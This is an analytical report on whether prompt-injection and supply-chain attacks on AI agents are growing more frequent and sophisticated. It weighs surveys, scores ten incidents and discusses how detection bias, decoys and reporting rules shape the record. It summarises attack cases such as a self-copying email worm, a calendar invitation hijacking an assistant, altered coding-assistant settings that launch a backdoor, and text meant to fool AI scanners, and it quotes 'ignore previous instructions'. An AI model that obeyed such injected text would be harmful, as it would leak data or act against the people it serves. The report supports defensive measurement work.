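In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) list every case behind their claim about how attacks have changed, which makes it easier to check. They collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded how far each progressed through a "kill chain", a list of the steps an intruder may take. Their chain has seven steps: getting text into the model's input, overcoming the model's restrictions, exploring the system, surviving into later sessions, receiving new instructions, spreading, and doing the final damage. They call prompts that behave like this "promptware", by analogy with malware.

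Attacks spread beyond where they started in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. But Brodt and colleagues describe at least five of those eight as demonstrations, and report no victim for any of them. The first financial loss they identify is $47,000, taken in November 2024 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa. The agent was part of a public game in which players tried to talk it into handing over the money, and the attack didn't spread.

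"Spreading" also covers several quite different things. Sorting the cases by the labels in the paper gives this picture:

| How the attack spread | 2024 (12 cases) | 2025 to January 2026 (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| It copied itself to other agents or users | 2 (Morris II, Prompt Infection) | 2 (AgentHopper, ZombieAgent) |
| It passed into other software through shared data or code | 0 | 3 (AgentFlayer, IdentityMesh, Copilot Backdoor) |
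| It used the agent's own permissions to reach further | 1 (APwT) | 3 (Invitation Is All You Need, Devin expose_port, Agentic ProbLLMs) |

Morris II, the email worm that CIS also cites, comes closest to what most people would call spreading. A malicious email made an assistant copy the email's instructions into its outgoing messages, where they could affect the recipients' assistants. In "Invitation Is All You Need", a calendar invitation made Google's assistant operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. This also counts as spreading, though it needs only one victim, because the attack moved from the assistant to other applications.

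Attacks that copied themselves fell from two of 12 cases to two of 21. Such small numbers can't establish a decline, but they can't establish much of a rise in the broader category either. If cases from both periods had been equally likely to spread, chance alone would produce a rise at least as large as the one from three in 12 to eight in 21 more than a third of the time. The absence of spreading in 2023 is weak evidence too. Even if the later rate of 38% had applied then, three cases would have included none that spread about one time in four:

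(13/21)³ ≈ 0.24

These calculations overstate the evidence for a trend because they treat the cases as random samples. Brodt and colleagues call the cases "prominent" and "popular", and researchers become prominent by demonstrating something new. A list compiled this way would tend to include more elaborate attacks over time even if criminals had changed nothing.

The paper's other main finding is that more attacks now go through four or more stages. The abstract reports at least 21 such attacks, the introduction reports at least 15, and the table of individual cases lists 22. In that table, they make up none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that. Some stages are easy to reach, though. An email that stays in a mailbox counts as surviving into later sessions, because an assistant may retrieve it again. EchoLeak reaches its fourth stage this way,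 with no extra work by the attacker.

The systems under attack did change, whatever the exact percentages. In 2023 researchers were attacking a search chatbot with a few plug-ins and a model that could read images. By 2025 they were attacking agents with memories, code execution and connections to other services, where a successful injection could have much wider effects. This change matters to any company that gives an agent more tools. But the evidence comes from researchers' attacks, and the dataset contains no sign that criminals have used an injection that spreads.

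### From 13% to 99%

Surveys of whether companies have been attacked give widely varying results. BusinessWorld's *99% of firms report attacks targeting AI apps, services* (2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks survey in which nearly every respondent reported an attack. In a survey by the research and advisory company Gartner (2025), about a third did. IBM's figure of 13%, which Aona explains, covers only breaches. The table also includes two surveys about readiness, by Cisco and the technology news site VentureBeat.

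| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries | At least one attack on AI applications and services in the past year | 99% |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders, March to May 2025 | An attack on AI applications through the prompt | 32% |
| Gartner | The same 302 | An attack on the infrastructure of generative AI applications | 29% |
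| IBM | 600 organisations that had already suffered a data breach | A breach of an AI model or application | 13% |
| Cisco | Not given in press accounts | Readiness to secure AI agents | 29% |
| VentureBeat | 100 technical decision-makers | Dedicated defences against prompt injection | 34.7% |

The gap between 99% and 32% is too large to be due to chance. Gartner's figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points if its 302 respondents had been chosen at random. The wording of the survey questions explains more of the gap. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that common attack paths in the Palo Alto Networks survey included compromised credentials and abuse of the connections through which programs reach a model. A company could therefore answer yes if somebody had tried a stolen password on an AI service. Gartner's question about the prompt is much closer to prompt injection,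 though it could also include a customer who tried to make a chatbot swear.

Both surveys cover AI applications in general, so neither measures the rate of attacks on agents. The results also depend on what respondents noticed and what they consider an attack. One security chief may count every blocked attempt, while another may count only intrusions. If the pump firm's purchasing agent leaked customer records and nobody noticed, the firm would honestly report no attack.

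Palo Alto Networks sells the kind of "agentic-first" security platform its report urges companies to adopt, so it has an interest in a high number. Its 99% figure is also nearly useless for tracking change, because the share of companies reporting at least one attack could hardly rise even if attacks doubled next year.

IBM's 13% is a share of breached organisations, because all 600 in its sample had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. OrcaRouter's report, as ThreatCluster summarises it, leaves out that condition and says that "13% of organizations have been breached through AI models". If, for illustration, one in ten organisations had suffered a breach in that period, IBM's result would imply 1.3% of all organisations.

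Cisco found that 83% of organisations planned to deploy AI agents but only 29% felt ready to secure them, according to Vectra AI. Help Net Security also reports the 29% figure, but neither account gives the sample or the exact question. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from reporting a gap between plans and readiness, though the gap may well be real. A company's confidence is also a poor guide to its security, because a firm that has watched its agent fail a test may feel less prepared than one that has never run a test.

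UD also gives the 34.7% without its source, describing it as the share of "organisations" with dedicated defences and placing it directly after figures that it credits to OWASP. Kelly traces it to VentureBeat's survey of 100 decision-makers. Since 34.7% of 100 is not a whole number, some respondents presumably skipped the question. Even if VentureBeat had chosen the respondents at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%.

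## Are the attacks becoming more sophisticated?

Surveys and counts at best measure how often people notice attacks, which is weak evidence of how skilful the attackers are. If a criminal sent the same email with hidden white-on-white text to ten times as many companies, attacks would become more common but no more sophisticated. A crude attack can also do more harm than a clever one, as happened with the ransomware on Langflow servers.

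### Five dimensions

An attack can be advanced in one respect and crude in another, so it helps to score each respect separately.

| Dimension | What it measures | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | How well the attack hides | No effort to hide | Hidden from a casual look | Also hard for security software or investigators to spot |
| Targeting | How precisely the attacker chose the victim | Any system that comes along | Users of one kind of product | A particular organisation or agent |
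| Linked steps | How many stages must succeed in turn | One | Two or three | Four or more |
| Adaptation | What the attacker did about defences | Nothing reported | Simple precautions | A method built to beat a particular defence |
| Reusable tooling | How easily the attacker can repeat the attack | One-off | A repeated text or method, or software for one campaign | Software for many campaigns |

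The seven-step kill chain that Brodt and colleagues use would count an attack's steps more finely. But it begins when text enters a model's input, so it can't describe the Drift theft, in which nobody sent the model anything. It also treats evasion as part of every step, which makes it hard to tell a long attack from a well-hidden one.

### Ten cases compared

The most recent case comes from Google's November 2026 threat report. A suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE attacked cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, the group invented recruiters, gave them AI-generated pictures, and sent its targets to fake meeting websites that asked them to run a script. Once inside a company, the group changed the Claude Code settings in the company's repositories. A developer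 who then started Claude Code could also trigger the download of a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

The group also named its GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Someone reviewing a list of tokens might mistake them for part of a familiar product. The changed settings made Claude Code run a command automatically, so the group didn't have to deceive the model.

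The next table compares this intrusion with nine earlier cases. Each date is when the attack happened or, if that is unclear, when it was reported.

| Date | Case | Concealment | Targeting | Linked steps | Adaptation | Reusable tooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Langflow break-ins | 0: none reported | 1: exposed servers of one product | 1: break in, install malware | 0: none reported | 2: general-purpose ransomware and botnet |
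| July 2025 | Wipe prompt in Amazon Q | 1: called the deletions "cleaning" | 2: one vendor's agent | 1: token, planted prompt, assistant | 0: none reported | 0: one prompt |
| August 2025 | Drift token theft | 2: valid tokens, deleted export job | 2: one supplier and its customers | 2: code, cloud, tokens, records | 1: checked request limits | 1: same method on many customers |
| August 2025 | Nx malware | 1: in a genuine package, but public uploads | 1: developers using Nx | 2: token, release, search, upload | 1: turned off permission requests | 1: one script, one campaign |
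| September 2025 | postmark-mcp | 2: fifteen clean versions first | 1: users of one email tool | 1: gain trust, alter the code | 0: none reported | 0: one package |
| December 2025 | Scam page for AI ad reviewers | 1: invisible text, but labelled in the code | 1: any AI ad reviewer | 1: fool the reviewer, then the buyer | 1: 24 attempts in case filters caught some | 1: apparently a list of published tricks |
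| February 2026 | Fake OpenClaw skills | 1: posed as useful skills | 1: OpenClaw users | 1: install the skill, run malware | 0: none reported | 1: many similar packages |
| July 2026 | Fake software licence | 1: text outside the visible page | 0: any agent that found it | 1: search result, page, payment | 1: small sums, perhaps to avoid alerts | 1: ten similar sites |
| September 2026 | UNC6780's DUSTMAKER | 2: files in coding assistants' folders | 1: developers using AI tools | 2: token, package, malware, stolen keys | 2: comments meant to stop AI scanners | 2: used across several registries |
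| November 2026 | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | 2: tokens named after Copilot | 2: chosen cryptocurrency companies | 2: recruiter, script, settings, backdoor | 0: none reported | 1: a backdoor, one known campaign |

The five cases up to September 2025 total 26 points, and the five later ones total 29. Adaptation rose from 2 points to 4, reusable tooling from 4 to 6, and concealment by one point. Linked steps stayed at 7, and precision of targeting fell from 7 to 5. If there is a trend, later attackers adapted more to defences and reused more of their work.

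The rise in the average score, from 5.2 points for the earlier cases to 5.8 for the later ones, depends heavily on UNC6780, whose malware scores 9. Without it, the later average falls to 5.0. Including EchoLeak among the earlier cases would also nearly erase the rise, by bringing their average to 5.7. Researchers reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and it would score 8 because it was well hidden, aimed at one product, and built to get past several defences in turn. It was a demonstration, so it doesn't belong in a table of attacks, but many published lists include both demonstrations and attacks.

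A stricter selection would include only the attacks that tried to influence a model. In date order, these are Amazon Q (which scores 4), Nx (6), the scam page (5), the fake licence (4) and DUSTMAKER (9). Only the last score suggests that attacks are growing more sophisticated.

Several scores are also debatable. Turning off an agent's permission requests, as the Nx malware did, could count as a method built to beat a particular defence. That would raise the earlier adaptation total to 3 and halve the increase. The table includes only attacks that someone discovered and described in enough detail to score, so it leaves out the best-hidden ones.

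### Four explanations for the same reports

**Attackers may really be getting better.** Unit 42 argues that the scam page's combination of methods shows attackers adopting "more sophisticated payloads". The page was more elaborate than the hidden lines in CVs and the anti-scraping messages that Unit 42 compares it with, but one page can't establish a trend.

Following one group over time would be a better test because it avoids the problem of choosing cases. UNC6780 comes closest to allowing this. Investigators who kept its malware from March 2026 could check whether it already contained the text meant to stop AI scanners. If it didn't, the group had learned a new technique by September.

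**Ordinary attackers may have moved to a new target.** Most of the table fits this explanation. The Langflow, Drift, postmark-mcp and OpenClaw attacks would have worked much the same way on software without a language model. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's fake recruiters resemble the fake technical tests that researchers have often attributed to North Korea, and only the final hiding place was new. ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew account of Google's September report, says attackers are stealing settings files and keys from the coding tools Cursor, Devin and Cline, as thieves have long done with other programs.

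John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Hindustan Times that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. He was talking about attackers in general, many of whom use AI themselves. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks to methods tailored to a model. That research dates from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents.

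To test this explanation, researchers could score the same groups' attacks on ordinary software over the same months. If those attacks had as many steps and were as well hidden as the attacks on agents, the groups would have brought their existing skills to agents. Clearly more advanced attacks on agents would suggest that the groups had developed methods specifically for them.

**Defenders may be finding and publicising more attacks.** Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET found thousands of malicious AI tools in public repositories in the first half of 2026, and that the number rose significantly in recent months. The article also cites Google's researchers, who say that the supply of open-source AI resources, such as MCP servers, has grown too. The malicious share may therefore not have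 changed.

Researchers also produce much of the news. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July 2026. The targets included an agent's memory and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. All four attacks were demonstrations, but anyone counting headlines would have seen a wave of attacks that month. Publicity also creates text that looks like an injection. Unit 42's article on the scam page starts with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples in it, which a careless scan could count as another injection.

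Security companies could measure this effect by running their newest detector on old files. VirusTotal held one malicious skill file for nearly two months before anyone recognised it, and its archive may well contain others. If a detector from late 2026 found malicious files equally often among skills submitted in January and October, the apparent growth would come from better detection.

**Old techniques may become profitable as agents become more capable.** Google argues that prompt injection used to be exotic, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Today's agents can send files and make payments, so a criminal might now make money by hiding instructions in white text on a white background, without improving the technique.

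A fair test would run the same older injections against agents from 2024 and 2026, each with the tools that companies normally connected to agents that year, and compare the damage. The result is hard to predict because some newer models resist injection much better. If criminals kept renewing their subscriptions to the injection generators that Proofpoint found, attacks on agents would presumably be profitable.

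Several of these explanations can be true together. UNC6780 seems to have applied ordinary supply-chain skills to a new target and then added a trick against AI scanners. Imitators who reuse its published malware could carry out more sophisticated attacks than before without becoming more skilled.

### An invented example

Better detection can produce a striking trend even if attackers change nothing. In this example all the numbers are invented. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts on companies' agents in each of two years. The number of attempts that defenders report depends on the share they are in a position to see and the share of those they recognise:

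reports = attempts × share visible × share detected

In the first year, defenders can see 20% of attempts and recognise half of those. In the second year, more companies keep logs and detectors improve, so the shares rise to 40% and 65%:

Year 1: 100 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10

Year 2: 100 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 26

Reports have risen by 160%, although attackers made exactly as many attempts as before.

Now suppose that the companies ran 1,000 agents in the first year and 4,000 in the second. Attempts per thousand agents fell from 100 to 25, and reports per thousand agents fell from 10 to 6.5. A security company could truthfully announce that reported attacks had more than doubled, even though the average agent faced a quarter as many attempts. The total is more useful for planning an investigation team, and the rate for deciding whether to run one more agent.

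The error can also go the other way, with the public record looking stable while attacks become more common and more sophisticated. If attackers doubled their attempts to 200 but hid them so well that detection fell from 50% to 25%, with visibility still at 20%, defenders would again report 10.

Detection can distort how sophisticated attacks appear even more than how many there appear to be. Suppose that 90 of 100 visible attempts are crude and 10 are skilful, and that defenders recognise 60% of the crude ones but only 10% of the skilful ones. They find 54 crude attempts and one skilful one, so 1.8% of the attempts they find are skilful. If a new tool then raises detection of skilful attempts to 40%, defenders find four of them, or 6.9% of a total of 58. The skilful share nearly quadruples even though the attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

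### Why successful attacks go unseen

None of the real shares is known, but there are good reasons to think that many successful attacks go unnoticed or unreported.

Suppose the pump firm's purchasing agent leaked a customer's records after reading a supplier's email. To find the cause, the firm would need the exact text the agent read, every tool it used and any changes to its memory. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts, who recommended recording all of these. The text is especially easy to lose because it may exist only while the agent is working. Some logs also record actions without their effects. For example, a log may show where on a web page an agent clicked but not that the click approved a payment.

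Few companies seem to have such records. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) describes a briefing in which only 21% of executives reported that they could fully see what their agents could access and which tools the agents used. The consortium behind AIUC-1, a security framework for agents, produced the briefing and would benefit if companies found their present controls inadequate. It also points out that two widely used governance frameworks, from NIST and the international standards body ISO, don't cover logging of prompt injections.

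Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that companies in the early stages of connecting language models to their systems don't yet need to trace what agents do. Waiting saves money, but if a company's first agent is attacked before tracing starts, investigators will have little evidence to work with.

According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a coding assistant sent a settings file containing production passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks, with no attacker involved. The assistant needed only one access token from the file but repeatedly read all of it. NordLayer, whose monitoring product detected the leak, has an interest in publicising it. But an injection that made an agent read the same file could easily have looked like routine work too.

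Users may not notice either. The security company Straiker tested office agents, including ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and found that 91% of successful attacks leaked data silently (SecurityInfoWatch's *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents*). The figure covers only successful attacks in Straiker's own tests, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. It suggests that a company relying on employees to report odd behaviour would miss most successful attacks.

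Valid credentials also hide attacks. The Drift intruder used genuine tokens, and Cloudflare learned of the theft only when its suppliers called six days later. An agent can act under its own account or with an employee's permissions. If the logs don't distinguish the two, investigators may blame an employee for something the agent did, or overlook an intruder who used the agent's access.

Even when investigators work out what happened, the public may learn very little. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant handled a case in which an intruder took over an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to collect thousands of other people's credentials in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) covers the case without naming the victim. The intruder used agents as a tool rather than attacking an enterprise agent, but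 clients whose agents are attacked have the same reasons for secrecy. When security companies publish anonymous cases, outsiders can't tell whether two of them describe the same incident.

The same case shows why attacks are hard to attribute. The intruder worked from the victim's cloud systems, so anyone attacked from there would have seen traffic from a legitimate organisation. Attackers also trade stolen credentials and copy injected text, which makes them harder still to identify.

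Most of these gaps make skilful attacks more likely to be missed than crude ones. An intruder who steals valid tokens, tells an agent to delete the injection and sends data out through an approved domain is much less likely to appear in the public record than someone who puts "ignore previous instructions" on a public page. The record therefore probably understates how sophisticated the best attacks are, but it doesn't show whether they are improving.

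### Repeated scans

The simplest way to measure change is to repeat the same search at regular intervals. Google scanned several web snapshots but published only a percentage. Khodayari and colleagues searched one snapshot, but their method would suit a public series because they describe how they built their phrase list and checked the matches. The work is also manageable, since collecting the data took about four weeks with 50 parallel processes.

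Khodayari and colleagues found injected pages on only 285 hosts in Common Crawl, so a series should count websites as well as pages. They searched only about half of the October 2025 snapshot, and a repeat would have to select its half the same way.

A fixed phrase list goes out of date as people change their wording. Researchers could keep the original list for comparison and also run each new list on the old snapshots, to separate new injections from old ones that earlier lists missed. This would still miss injections in email and private documents, where attacks on companies are more likely to arrive.

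### Shared decoys

The Shadowserver Foundation's decoys already record attempts to exploit the Langflow flaw, and researchers have started building decoys specifically for AI systems. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes one that imitated an unprotected server running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Visitors used the models without permission, hid malware in model files and uploaded fake models under existing names.

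Some of these visitors clearly understood that they were attacking an AI system, but others were less careful. One campaign, from a Russian internet provider, put CVE numbers into the names of models, and some of the numbers were unrelated to the target or didn't exist. A decoy that records such details can help measure attackers' skill as well as the number of attacks, but this one was a model server rather than an agent, and it had no company mailbox or customer records to steal.

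A decoy purchasing agent with its own email address and invented customers would be a closer match. If several organisations ran identical copies and counted attempted attacks in the same way, they could compare the results from year to year. But attackers who research a company before writing to it would probably ignore one with no history, so the decoys would mostly attract mass mailings.

Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an automated attacker correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. As such tools spread, decoys could record fewer and cruder attacks even if real attacks were becoming more frequent and skilful.

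### Common definitions and reporting rules

Two widely used definitions produce different counts. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 treats an attempt to steal or damage something as an attack, whereas the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which harm occurred. If the pump firm's mail filter stopped a hidden prompt, that would be an attack under the ISO/IEC definition but not an incident under the OECD's. A database that recorded attempts, compromises and harm in separate columns could be used with either definition.

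Pustozerova and colleagues say that no security reporting standard for AI agents exists yet. They propose a preliminary list of what a report should contain, including the agent's tools, its memory, how much it could do without approval, and whom it acted for. They haven't settled which items should be compulsory, and long reports could discourage companies from filing any.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some incidents, but that requirement covers few of the attacks described here. Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act reserves that category for uses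 such as hiring and credit decisions. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents separately, to the EU's AI Office.

Article 73 also requires a report only when there is harm. If a high-risk agent followed a hidden prompt but a filter stopped the stolen data from leaving, its provider would not have to report the attack under that article. Data protection law may require a company to report a loss of personal data, but that report might not mention that an agent was involved.

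The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't explicitly require those logs to include tool calls, changes to memory or tasks passed from one agent to another. If an attacker planted a false memory and waited seven months to exploit it, the company could already have deleted the logs from when it was planted.

Fear of exposure is a harder problem. Companies may not report an attack if doing so could reveal trade secrets or lead to punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law requires people to report safety problems, protects those who do, and requires identifying details to be removed. A similar scheme for agents would have far fewer cases at first, so readers might recognise a victim from its industry and the tools it used.

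Criminals could also exploit the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company mainly to force it to publish confidential details, or design an attack that the required logs wouldn't capture. Companies could reduce the risk by giving fuller reports to investigators in confidence and publishing only broad categories, but outside researchers would then have less evidence for judging whether attacks were becoming more sophisticated.
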